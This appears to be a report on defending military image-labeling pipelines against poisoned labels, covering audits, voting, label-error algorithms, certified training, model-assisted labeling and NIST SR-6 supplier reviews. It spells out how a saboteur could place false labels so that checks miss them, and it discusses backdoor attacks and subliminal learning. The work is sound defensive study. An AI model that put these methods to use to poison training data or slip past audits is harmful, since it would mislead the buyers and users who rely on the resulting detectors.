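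Annotators can also learn to recognize gold items. When a vendor reuses a small pool, they notice the repeats and flag them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that the method can fail when annotators collude, presumably because they can compare tasks and work out which ones everyone gets. It also describes how to produce new gold items cheaply by having software alter labeled items and people check the alterations. New gold items don't help against a quality manager, who may have the list of them and their answers.

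### Several answers to the same question

A vendor can ask three people to label each object and keep the majority answer. If a fraction f of the workforce colludes on a false answer and the vendor assigns work at random, the colluders win the vote on an item when at least two of the three are assigned to it. The probability is

3f²(1 − f) + f³

The table gives the share of items that colluders control, from the same reasoning applied to larger numbers of votes.

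| Colluders' share of the workforce | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 1.2% |

With three votes, colluders who make up 5 percent of the workforce would control about four of the 500 launchers, and at 20 percent they would control about 52. They would have to make up about 43 percent to control 200, so voting is a strong defense against ordinary annotators, although it triples the cost of labeling.

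Voting protects hard images much less, because honest mistakes add to the colluders' wrong votes. Suppose each honest annotator mistakes a blurred launcher for a truck 30 percent of the time. The majority is then wrong 22 percent of the time with no colluders, and 41 percent of the time if 20 percent of the workforce colludes.

Voting does not help if the vendor is compromised. Recounting the individual votes reveals whether a manager changed the winning answer, but not whether the manager invented the votes.

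### Measuring agreement

Vendors often report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people who label the same item independently give the same answer. The raw percentage can be misleading when one class is very common. Two annotators who each answer "car" nine times in ten without looking at the images will agree on 82 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

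Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each class. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two annotators who never looked would score about 0.

A high kappa can still hide an attack on a rare class. Suppose two people label 10,000 vehicles, of which 9,000 are cars, 950 are trucks and 50 are launchers. The first labels them all correctly, and so does the second, except for labeling 20 launchers "truck". They agree on 99.8 percent of vehicles and chance agreement is 81.9 percent, so kappa is 0.99, even though the second annotator has mislabeled 40 percent of the launchers. The buyer has to calculate agreement for launchers alone to see this.

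Klie and colleagues also warn that agreement does not guarantee correct labels. Annotators who follow a bad rule, such as the one that classed armed pickups as civilian, can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Many projects collect a second annotator's label for only a small part of the data, which often leaves too few items to measure agreement reliably, and fewer still for each class.

### Estimating who is reliable

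Majority voting gives every annotator the same weight. In the late 1970s, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed an alternative model that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls it one of the most influential models in the field.

The Dawid-Skene model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true class. If the matrices were known, the probability that item i belongs to class k would follow from the answers it received:

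P(yᵢ = k | answers) ∝ πₖ ∏ₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ | k)

Here πₖ is the share of items in class k, zᵢₘ is annotator m's answer for item i, and θₘ(z | k) is the probability that annotator m answers z when the true class is k.

Suppose launchers and trucks are equally common. Annotator A is right 95 percent of the time on both. B and C each label 98 percent of trucks correctly but call 40 percent of launchers "truck". If A answers "truck" while B and C answer "launcher", the weights are 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for a launcher and 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00038 for a truck. The probability of a launcher is 98 percent, because B and C almost never call a truck a launcher. The method can also overrule a majority whose members often make the particular mistake in question.

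In practice nobody knows the matrices, so a program has to estimate them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the procedure. The program first estimates the probability of each class for every item, typically starting from the majority votes. It then recalculates each annotator's matrix as if those probabilities were the truth, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

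*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the Dawid-Skene model in a simulation with 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. With five answers per item, the model recovered 94 percent of the true labels, compared with 87 percent for majority voting. The gap shrank to about 3 points when mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries. It grew to 9 to 11 points when annotators' errors depended on the class, because the model estimates a separate error rate for each class.

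That last result is encouraging for detecting targeted mislabeling, but the simulation had only two classes and 1,500 items. When a class is rare, there are few labels from each annotator for the model to use. If 500 launchers each get three votes, spread evenly across 250 annotators, each person votes on about six. Someone who gets three of six wrong might be a saboteur or might have seen the blurred ones. An extension called GLAD estimates how hard each item is, which should help with blurred images, but it gives each annotator a single ability score, so it cannot single out a person who fails only on launchers.

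The model also assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true class is known, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Annotators who collude break this assumption. If they outnumber honest annotators on launchers, the program will treat the false answer as correct and rate the honest annotators as unreliable.

### Algorithms that look for wrong labels

Software can search a whole dataset for labels that don't fit their images. Confident learning, the best-known method, first trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the rest, so that the model doesn't just repeat labels it has memorized. For each class j, the method then calculates a threshold tⱼ, the average probability the model gives to class j on items labeled j. It flags an item labeled i as suspect if the model gives some other class j a probability of at least tⱼ.

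This method can find false labels that are scattered evenly over 40 percent of the launchers. The model gives every clearly visible launcher a probability of about 0.6, so the threshold is also about 0.6, and perhaps half of the false labels score above it. But if the saboteur puts the 200 false labels on the 220 launchers that stand in snow, the model gives those launchers a probability of only 0.09. Nearly all the remaining correct labels are on launchers that the model recognizes easily, so the threshold rises to about 0.94, far above the probability for any of the 200 falsely labeled launchers. The 20 correct labels in snow look like mistakes instead, and a program that deletes suspects could remove them.

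Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, tested confident learning and two other filters on two collections of satellite and aerial scenes after changing between 10 and 70 percent of the training labels. One of the other filters tracks how strongly the model favors an item's label over the best alternative during training, and the other flags items whose neighbors mostly have different labels. When 10 percent of the labels were wrong, all three filters left less than 2 percent wrong. Confident learning found the smallest share of the wrong labels in 23 of 24 settings, though it was often the best at estimating how many there were.

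All three filters did worse when the errors fell on a few pairs of classes, which is how a saboteur would place them. The test also used balanced classes and an error rate at least 500 times that of the launcher example. Kröber and colleagues say that real satellite datasets are usually harder and less balanced.

The published test closest to a military one used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition with Noisy Labels* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several filters that use each example's loss during training to find wrong labels. Models tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so examples with wrong labels usually have a high loss early in training. DivideMix, one of these filters, sorts examples into low-loss and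 high-loss groups and replaces the labels in the high-loss group with its own guesses.

With 20 percent of the labels changed at random, DivideMix raised accuracy from 86 to 97 percent. When the same share of labels was swapped between similar vehicles, such as the two tanks, plain training scored 95 percent and DivideMix scored 87. Most of the other filters also did worse than plain training on the swaps, so a buyer who used one as a precaution could have ended up with a weaker model. Fu and colleagues did better with a method that also uses physical features of the radar echo. With 40 percent of the labels swapped, it scored 91 percent and DivideMix scored 77.

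Labels for object detectors need a different search, because many of the errors are missing boxes. Penquitt and colleagues tested four ways of ranking suspected errors against the real errors they had found. The simplest method worked best. It runs a detector, lists every object the detector finds that has no matching label, and ranks those objects by the detector's score. At its best setting, it found 44 to 62 percent of the errors, depending on the dataset, and 28 to 57 percent of its suspects were real errors. Reviewing the whole list found at least 98 percent of the errors, but a reviewer would have had to check roughly 50 to 250 suspects for each real one. The more elaborate methods had looked better in earlier studies, which mostly used artificial errors.

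*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann, 2025) similarly found that even the best methods missed up to 66 percent of errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trained a model on artificial mistakes and reported 459 real ones in Cityscapes. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues counted more than 3,600 in the same dataset under their stricter definition. The two studies count errors differently, but the gap suggests that the earlier one missed many.

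Nogueira and colleagues rank whole satellite images by how bad their labels look, so that a buyer with a limited budget can recheck the worst first. One of their methods trains ten networks to outline buildings, combines the outlines by voting, and compares the result with the annotators' outlines. The artificial errors in their data were large, such as deleting 30 to 60 percent of the buildings in an image. A single missing launcher among hundreds of correct labels would barely change an image's rank.

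Some algorithms also correct the labels. Paudice and colleagues tried giving each training example the most common label among its nearest neighbors. This almost completely undid their attack on 20 percent of the labels in three small datasets. The method works best on false labels that differ from those around them, and it needs a small set of labels that the buyer trusts. The researchers left the study of attackers who avoid detection or work together to future research. In the snow example, a launcher's nearest neighbors are mostly other launchers with false labels, so this method might replace the true labels with false ones.

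### Training that limits the damage

Another approach leaves the false labels in place and limits their effect on the model's predictions. It produces a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that a particular prediction would stay the same if an attacker had changed up to a stated number of training labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gave the first guarantee of this kind, using simple linear classifiers.

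*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method that also works for deep networks. It splits the training labels into many separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote. Each model can use all the images but only the labels in its own part, so one false label can affect only one vote. If 701 models vote "launcher" and 200 vote "truck", an attacker who switches 250 votes from "launcher" to "truck" makes the count 451 to 450, and "launcher" still wins. The prediction therefore stays the same whichever 250 labels the attacker flips.

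On MNIST's handwritten digits, at least half the test images were safe against more than 600 flipped labels, or 1 percent of the total. The figure was over 300 for CIFAR-10's small photographs and 176 for a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. For comparison, the FLIP backdoor attack on an unprotected CIFAR-10 model succeeded 55 percent of the time with 300 flips.

This scheme works poorly for rare classes. If a program spreads 500 launchers over 1,000 parts, about 61 percent of the models get no labeled launchers and so don't learn to vote for that class. Using ten parts gives each model about 50 launchers, but the largest possible lead is then ten votes, which guarantees the result against at most five flipped labels.

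A newer method eases this trade-off. Levine and Feizi assume that a single flip is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips it would take to change each model's vote. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this calculation certified up to 26.5 percent more flips for the median test image than 1,000 parts without it. The exact calculation applies to an idealized network of infinite width, so it is some way from applying to a working detector. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends guarantees to attackers who change labels, training images and the test image together.

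The training data limit how many label flips any certificate can cover. In the earlier example of 100 blurred launchers that look just like 60 blurred trucks, relabeling 21 launchers leaves 79 labels for "launcher" and 81 for "truck". A valid certificate for a model trained on those labels could not exceed 20 flips. Better mathematics would not raise that limit, but adding correctly labeled launchers would.

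### Test labels from a separate supplier

When one vendor labels both the training data and the test data, a consistent false label can raise the test score. Suppose the test set has 100 launchers, 40 of them in snow, and the model has learned to classify launchers as trucks when they are in snow. If the vendor has also labeled those 40 "truck", the test set appears to have 60 launchers, and the model detects all of them. Scored against correct labels, the same model detects 60 out of 100.

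A buyer can avoid this by having its own analysts or a different company label the test set. The two suppliers should not share staff or subcontractors, and the first should never see the test images. They also need separately reviewed labeling guides, because two honest companies that follow the same bad rule will make the same mistake. An agency with a single labeling contractor, such as NGA under Sequoia, would have to arrange the second source outside that contract.

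The test set can be small if it has enough examples of the classes that matter. With 100 launchers, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, small enough to distinguish it from 90 percent. A low score does not prove that anyone mislabeled the training data, since launchers may be hard to detect. To find out, the buyer can ask the second supplier to also relabel some of the training images and check where the two sets of labels differ.

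### The cost of relabeling everything

There seems to be no published price for having experts relabel a military dataset, so the figures here are a rough estimate. If an expert needs 30 seconds per object and costs $60 an hour, including overhead, relabeling a million objects would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of one person's work, and cost $500,000. Having three experts label each object independently would cost $1.5 million. Relabeling the 100 million annotations that Scale AI reports for the Defense Department just once would cost $50 million and take more than 400 years of one person's work.

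A program like Sequoia, which has a ceiling of $708 million, could pay for the checking. Finding people to do it would be harder, because imagery analysts who can tell one launcher from another have other work. The result would still be imperfect, judging by how many objects remained unlabeled in the four public datasets after they were relabeled.

Relabeling only the objects that someone could plausibly have confused with a launcher is much cheaper. At the same rates, experts could review all 100,000 objects labeled "truck" for about $50,000, and they would see all 200 false labels. They would miss launchers that the annotator had not boxed, so they would also need to search some images from scratch.

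### Which attacks each check catches

In the table, the attacker tries to hide a few false labels in a rare class. The last column covers a vendor manager who alters finished labels or writes a false rule into the labeling guide.

| Check | One annotator | Colluding annotators | Vendor manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit by the buyer | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Audit of the rare class by the buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
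| Gold items | If they cover the class | Not if they share answers | No |
| Majority vote | Yes | If they are few | No |
| Dawid-Skene | With enough votes on the class | If they are few | No |
| Error-finding algorithms | If the false labels are scattered | If scattered | If scattered |
| Certified training | Up to the stated number of flips | Up to the stated number | Up to the stated number |
| Independent test labels | Shows the failure, not the cause | Shows the failure | Shows the failure |

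Random audits, gold items and voting all work well against a careless annotator. Only checks that the buyer controls are much use against a vendor manager. The most direct of these is an audit of the rare class, which depends on experts who choose the sample themselves and apply the buyer's own definition of a launcher.

Independent test labels rarely expose a backdoor, because the test images are unlikely to contain the trigger. Auditing labels class by class is more likely to catch an attack like FLIP, which mislabels a large share of one class. But some poisoned images have labels that look correct. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks that alter an image slightly, so that a model confuses it with something else while a person still sees what the label describes. An annotator who can only enter labels cannot alter the images, but an engineer who handles the image files could, and an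 expert who checked the labels would approve them.

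## Labels made by models

Labeling vendors can also use model-assisted labeling, in which a model drafts the labels and people review them. Companies sell it mainly as a way to work faster. Because fewer people enter labels, it also limits the harm an ordinary annotator can do by entering false ones, but it gives more influence to whoever trains the model and whoever labels the first examples.

### How the loop works

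Annotators first label a small part of the dataset, called the seed set, by hand. Engineers train a model on it and run the model over the next batch of images. For each object it detects, the model outputs a box, a class and a confidence score. Reviewers accept, correct or delete these proposals and add boxes for objects that the model missed. The engineers add the reviewed labels to the training data, retrain the model and move on to the next batch. Ideally, each round needs fewer corrections.

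Carefully reviewing every proposed label would save little time, so vendors try to send people only the doubtful ones. Latent AI's *Latent Assisted Label* describes a tool for military data that flags low-confidence results and learns from what experts enter. Seekr, a subcontractor of Enabled Intelligence, plans something similar. Its *Explainability Starts at the Label* (2026) describes software agents that would assess the quality of labels, put ambiguous cases first in line for human review, and record the data and criteria behind each decision. If this record-keeping works, it would improve on ordinary annotation, where a person usually leaves only a label.

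### Use in military programs

There seems to be no public figure for the share of military labels that models draft. NGA's stated aims include turning analysts' recorded observations into labels, getting more analyst feedback to its models, and exploring synthetic labeling, presumably meaning labels generated by software. *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition* (Hepburn, 2025) reports that the Army awarded prizes in September 2025 for automated ways to check and prepare training data. Latent AI was one of the winners. The prizes show that the Army wants such tools, but not that it uses them widely.

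The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) sought new labeling providers in 2026, partly because generative AI is changing the industry. According to its notice, *TSM Special Topic*, bounding boxes and class names are no longer enough to train autonomous vehicles and weapons. The office also wants labels for weather, lighting, an object's size and direction, and how much of it is hidden. It doesn't explicitly request model-assisted labeling, but filling in ten fields per vehicle by hand would be expensive, so vendors have a strong reason to automate the work.

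Analysts already review labels made by models in the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform. Its computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video, and people remain responsible for validating the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. This review is part of finding targets and is separate from making training data. If NGA did train models on these decisions, many more people would be supplying labels, since CSIS estimates that the platform has roughly 80,000 users.

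Seekr concedes that automated labeling has mostly failed until now because it works well on common cases but poorly on rare ones. The company has a product to sell and has published no results for its own agents. But poor performance on rare cases is a serious weakness, because a few false labels do the most harm in rare classes.

### A few false labels at the start

The earlier dataset has a million objects, including 500 missile launchers, 220 of them in snow. If the vendor picks 5 percent of the objects at random as the seed set, it will contain about 25 launchers, 11 of them in snow. A saboteur who labels ten of those 11 "truck" could teach the model to propose "truck" for nearly all of the other 209 launchers in snow. Without the model, the saboteur would have to enter about 200 false labels to spoil that many. A careful vendor would put more launchers in the seed set, and the saboteur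 would then need more false labels.

Flagging low-confidence results would not help much here. The model learned from ten of the 11 examples that such an object is a truck, so its confidence in the wrong answer could be around 90 percent, and the tool would send reviewers to other images.

If reviewers do look at all 209 proposals, the outcome depends on the share c that they correct. After the review, the number of false labels on the 220 launchers in snow is

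10 + 209(1 − c)

The retrained model will probably recognize launchers in snow only if fewer than half of these labels are false, which requires reviewers to correct more than about 52 percent of the proposals. If they correct 70 percent, about 73 false labels remain and the next model learns to recognize the launchers. If they correct 30 percent, about 156 false labels remain with the reviewers' approval, and the next model repeats the mistake.

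These problems can arise without sabotage. Annotators who work separately make different mistakes, which mostly cancel out in training, but a model tends to make the same mistake on every image of the same kind. An honest misunderstanding in the seed set, or a fault in the pretrained model that the vendor started from, can therefore spread through the whole dataset. The pretrained model may come from yet another company.

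Model-assisted labeling makes it easier to catch a reviewer who deliberately changes correct labels to wrong ones. If the vendor logs every proposal and every change, a reviewer who keeps changing "launcher" to "truck" will stand out from colleagues who don't. A patient saboteur can avoid this by accepting the model's mistakes, which looks the same as trusting the model too much.

### How often reviewers accept suggestions

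People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias known as anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it with 410 crowd workers who tagged excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the workers chose from 20 tags about health and vaccination, and five people tagged each of 200 excerpts. Some worked unaided, while others saw tags that GPT-4 suggested, shown as text, as text that named AI as the source, or as tags already highlighted on the screen.

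The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested tags that the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers.

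These figures give a rough estimate of c. Without help, a majority of workers rejected 60 percent of GPT-4's tags. With the suggestions on screen, a majority rejected 13 to 19 percent. If the tags that a majority accepted without help would also have been accepted with the suggestions on screen, reviewers overturned only 22 to 32 percent of the suggestions that unaided workers would have rejected. At that rate, the model's mistake in the launcher example would remain.

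Reviewers of military images might do better, because a launcher in plain view leaves less room for doubt than a conversation does. Tagging a conversation takes interpretation, so a tag that unaided workers rejected was not necessarily wrong, and some suggestions may have reminded people of a tag they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues also say that specialists may be less easily swayed than crowd workers. But identifying a blurred launcher also takes judgment, and Penquitt and colleagues saw a similar bias among people who labeled images.

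A model's suggestions can greatly change how often workers apply a rare tag. Unaided workers applied the tag "basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19.

Anchoring also distorts tests. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 when its output was scored against the tags of unaided workers. The same output scored 0.79 against the tags of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. People who label a test set should therefore never see proposals from the model under test. Showing annotators the same suggestions also raises agreement between them, whether or not their answers are right.

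One remedy is to hide the model's answer until the annotator has answered. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels short texts in several languages with attributes of the speaker, does this. The method keeps the annotator's first answer independent of the model's, but the vendor loses most of the labor savings it hoped for.

### Annotators who secretly use chatbots

A vendor that hasn't adopted model-assisted labeling may still receive model-made labels from its workers. For the first well-known estimate of this kind of use, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

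A larger team repeated the exercise that July on Prolific, a crowd platform for researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated language model use at about a third among 168 workers who had no instructions about it. They then tested ways to prevent it with a new group of 720. The estimate fell from 28 percent with no restrictions to 16 percent when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Asking workers afterward was unreliable. Of 31 workers with clear signs of model use, such as leftover text from the ChatGPT page, only 11 admitted it.

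These figures are dated and may not carry over to labeling. A chatbot can save a worker the effort of writing a summary, but choosing "truck" from a menu already takes only one click. However, Veselovsky and colleagues noted in 2023 that new tools could already interpret images and work without copying and pasting, and they expected their estimates to become outdated quickly. The spam in Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" program also included GPT text, which shows that chatbot use had spread to paid training-data work.

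Secret chatbot use weakens any check that relies on independent answers. Suppose one annotator in three asks the same chatbot, and the vendor keeps the majority of three answers. At least two of the three will come from the chatbot 26 percent of the time, by the same formula used for colluding annotators. Even with 11 votes, the chatbot's answers would form a majority 12 percent of the time. If the chatbot mistakes a certain launcher for a truck, the annotators who use it will agree on the wrong answer without coordinating, and the Dawid-Skene model would give them higher reliability estimates because they agree.

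Gold items (tasks with known answers) would probably not expose these annotators. In the Prolific study, summaries that appeared to come from a model were much more alike than human ones and kept more of the essential keywords (40 percent against 31 percent). An annotator who copies from a good chatbot may therefore score above average on gold items.

Staff who label classified images on an isolated network can't easily consult a public chatbot, so the problem mainly concerns unclassified work that people do at home. Pasting a military image into a chatbot there creates a second problem, because it sends the image to another company.

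### Preferences that pass through correct answers

Checking labels one by one may not be enough, because even correct labels might do harm. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model acquires another model's traits by training on outputs that seem unrelated to those traits.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. In some experiments, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

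The usual explanation relies on the shared starting point. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the original model. Giving the teacher its preference moves them a small distance ε in some direction d, to θ₀ + εd, where d has length 1. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's parameters from θ₀ by some other step s. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

‖s‖² − 2ε(s · d)

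The product s · d is positive if the two steps point partly the same way. If s is also small enough, the whole expression is negative, so the student has moved closer to the teacher. The same parameters produce both the numbers and the answers about animals, so the student can acquire the preference too. There is no particular reason to expect a student that starts from different parameters to move in the direction d.

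The experiment closest to image labeling used models that process both pictures and text. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained one teacher to prefer pictures of one animal and a control teacher to have no preference. Both then counted the geometric shapes in images and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. For four shapes, for example, any eight numbers from 25 to 49 were correct. The researchers kept only images that both teachers had answered correctly, so a buyer who checked every answer would have found no errors. Students of the first teacher still picked its favorite animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of the control teacher did. The effect varied with the animal and the model, and it could grow with more training data.

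Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student models must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same parameters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports exceptions, mostly in small language models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students favored the target animal more than any control student did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the original training data both differed, 19 percent did, by a median of 0.8 points. A shared base model therefore seems to make the effect much stronger without being necessary.

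The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the wording of the instructions around the task. It also disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect while training all 160 million parameters of a model.

This risk is remote for a military buyer. These experiments passed on preferences, mostly for animals, and none made a detector miss a class of vehicle. A teacher model that has to give the correct class name also has much less choice than one picking eight numbers from a range, although it has some choice in exactly where to place the edges of a box. An easy precaution is to build the buyer's model on a different pretrained model from the one that proposes the labels.

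### Models that check labels

A model can also help find mistakes in labels that people made. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators labeled more than 10,000 texts, and an expert then reviewed the texts that a language model had labeled differently. In several cases the model was right. For instance, it marked an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian, which the annotators had missed. Such examples don't show how often a model is right.

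Penquitt and colleagues still provide the most useful measurements for images. Their best method found only about half of the real errors, so it can show experts where to look but cannot replace them.

A second model is a weak check on the first. Schroeder and colleagues compared tags from GPT-4 with tags from Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, and the F1 score was 0.62. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' tags, and Llama scored 0.44. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the workers, and some of that agreement may be shared mistakes. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably match people better.

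A checker is most valuable for auditing a rare class cheaply. Suppose 200 of 100,000 objects labeled "truck" are actually launchers. If a checker recognizes 80 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of real trucks for launchers, it flags about 1,160 objects, including 160 launchers. At 50 cents per object, the rate assumed earlier, experts could review the flagged objects for about $580, while reviewing all 100,000 would cost $50,000.

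This works only if the checker learned to recognize launchers from labels that the vendor did not supply. Otherwise its labels could match the false ones, and an expert who reviewed only the disagreements would never see them.

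## Supplier assessments under SR-6

In addition to the label checks described so far, a buyer can assess the company that supplies the labels, and can start before the first label arrives. The US control for this is SR-6, "Supplier Assessments and Reviews". At best, an assessment shows who could falsify labels, who might have a reason to, and whether the vendor would notice, but it cannot show whether a particular label is right.

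### What the control requires

SR-6, a one-sentence control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, requires an organization to assess and review, as often as it decides, the supply-chain risks of its suppliers or contractors and of the system, component or service they provide.

Under NIST's discussion of SR-6, a review includes the supplier's security procedures, foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and the supplier's ability to assess its own second-tier and third-tier suppliers. The buyer can do the review or hire an independent reviewer. The evidence can include written procedures, public information and all-source intelligence, which combines secret reporting with open sources. NIST suggests watching open sources for signs of stolen information and poor quality control. The Scale AI instruction manuals that anyone with the link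 could open in 2025 would have been such a sign.

SR-6 sets no minimum standard that a vendor must meet. A program can assess a vendor, find serious problems, hire it anyway and still satisfy the control, although the authorizing official then has to accept the risk. The wording on subcontractors is also weak. It covers whether the vendor can assess its subcontractors, so a program could complete a review without learning which company's staff label the data.

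SR-6 does not clearly cover labels, but NIST's supply-chain guidance, described below, makes it hard to justify leaving labeling vendors out. The guidance tells agencies to consider supply-chain risk in any purchase where a contractor might compromise the integrity of their information. A program office that wanted to avoid the work could still argue that a labeling vendor supplies nothing SR-6 lists. SR-6 refers to systems, components and services, and DoD's definition of a system component mentions hardware, software and firmware. The neighboring control on provenance, SR-4, adds "associated data".

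An optional addition, SR-6(1), goes beyond document review by calling for the organization or a third party to analyze or test the supply chain's "elements, processes, and actors". The elements include tools, so a model that drafts labels would count. A buyer could use SR-6(1) to slip images with known answers into a subcontractor's queue, or to pick 20 finished labels and ask the vendor who made each one. Another addition, SR-5(2), covers inspecting the product itself before the buyer accepts it. For labels, this would include the class-by-class audits described earlier.

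NIST lets each organization decide how often to review its suppliers, but the rules for cloud services require a review at least once a year. myctrl.tools' *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews*, which reproduces DoD's requirements for cloud systems that hold nonpublic data, gives this minimum, and Cloudaware's *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews (M)(H)* gives the same one for FedRAMP, the government-wide cloud program. Cloud providers must also ensure that their vendors build and test systems in line with NIST SP 800-171 or a comparable standard. SP 800-171 sets out how contractors should protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but the government requires its holders to protect. These rules would apply to a labeling platform that a vendor runs for the military as a cloud service, but they might not apply to a vendor whose staff log in to a government network.

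Data labeling contractors can change a lot within a year. Enabled Intelligence roughly quadrupled its staff within weeks of winning the Sequoia contract, so a review finished just before the award would soon have been out of date.

SR-7, the control on operational security, can make these reviews harder. NIST says it may mean withholding mission information from suppliers or using intermediaries to hide who the customer is. This gives official support to the kind of secrecy that surrounded the crowd work for Project Maven. But a buyer that hides its identity from a subcontractor can't send inspectors to the subcontractor's office without revealing itself.

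### What NIST tells assessors to look for

SR-6 does not specify how to assess a supplier, but NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), also known as SP 800-161, lists 18 risk factors for federal agencies to use. Using the same factors each time lets an agency compare suppliers and track each one over the years.

Six of the factors concern the purchase, including how critical the product is, what government data the supplier will see, and how much the agency depends on that supplier. Under Sequoia, for example, NGA would have to record that one company holds the whole contract. The other 12 concern the supplier and its product, including finances, past performance, personnel, physical security, cybersecurity and legal record. Warning signs for personnel include high turnover and the lack of an insider-threat program.

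The entry on foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) is the longest. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, direct or indirect, to decide matters that affect the company's management or operations. The power counts "whether or not exercised". The definition has no minimum shareholding, so a foreign investor with 10 percent of the shares and a veto over the budget could matter more than a passive one with 40 percent. Assessors should also look at subcontractors' owners, executives' ties to foreign governments, and laws that force companies to cooperate with a country's security services.

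A vendor's owners may be far from its annotators. Hovde gives the example of Sapien, which began in Canada and has its headquarters in San Francisco but employs annotators around the world, particularly in China. The Chinese government often helps labeling companies with low-interest loans and cheap office space, though Hovde does not say that Sapien received this help. A US vendor that accepted such a loan would have no foreign shareholder to report, but a foreign government could pressure it by calling in the loan.

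NIST warns that a risk indicator does not by itself make a supplier unacceptable. This is sensible because almost any labeling vendor with a foreign office would have several indicators. Agencies should consider every factor for critical suppliers but may choose which ones to examine for others.

Each assessment ends with a severity level. Levels 3 to 5 are for risks that involve an adversary, ranging from a risk to several agencies to an imminent threat to national security. Level 2 is for high risks that are associated with something critical but involve no adversary. All other risks are level 1. An agency must report risks at level 3 or above to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that can recommend excluding a supplier from government work.

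This scale fits labeling badly, because the level depends on intent and wrong labels rarely reveal it. A vendor that mislabels a fifth of the missile launchers could pose a level 2 risk if its annotators were tired and a level 4 risk if a foreign intelligence service was paying them. NIST lets assessors record a threat as indeterminate but defines no level for that. Under a literal reading, a high risk of unknown origin falls into level 1, along with trivial risks. But NIST also says to choose the level that most closely describes the result, so an assessor could reasonably pick level 2, or a higher level if an adversary seems likely.

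### The Defense Department's AI guide

The tailoring guide that DoD issued in July 2025 includes SR-6 in its recommended controls for both AI models and the infrastructure that hosts them. Because the guide counts the data set as part of the model, the recommendation for models is the clearest official sign that SR-6 should cover labeling vendors.

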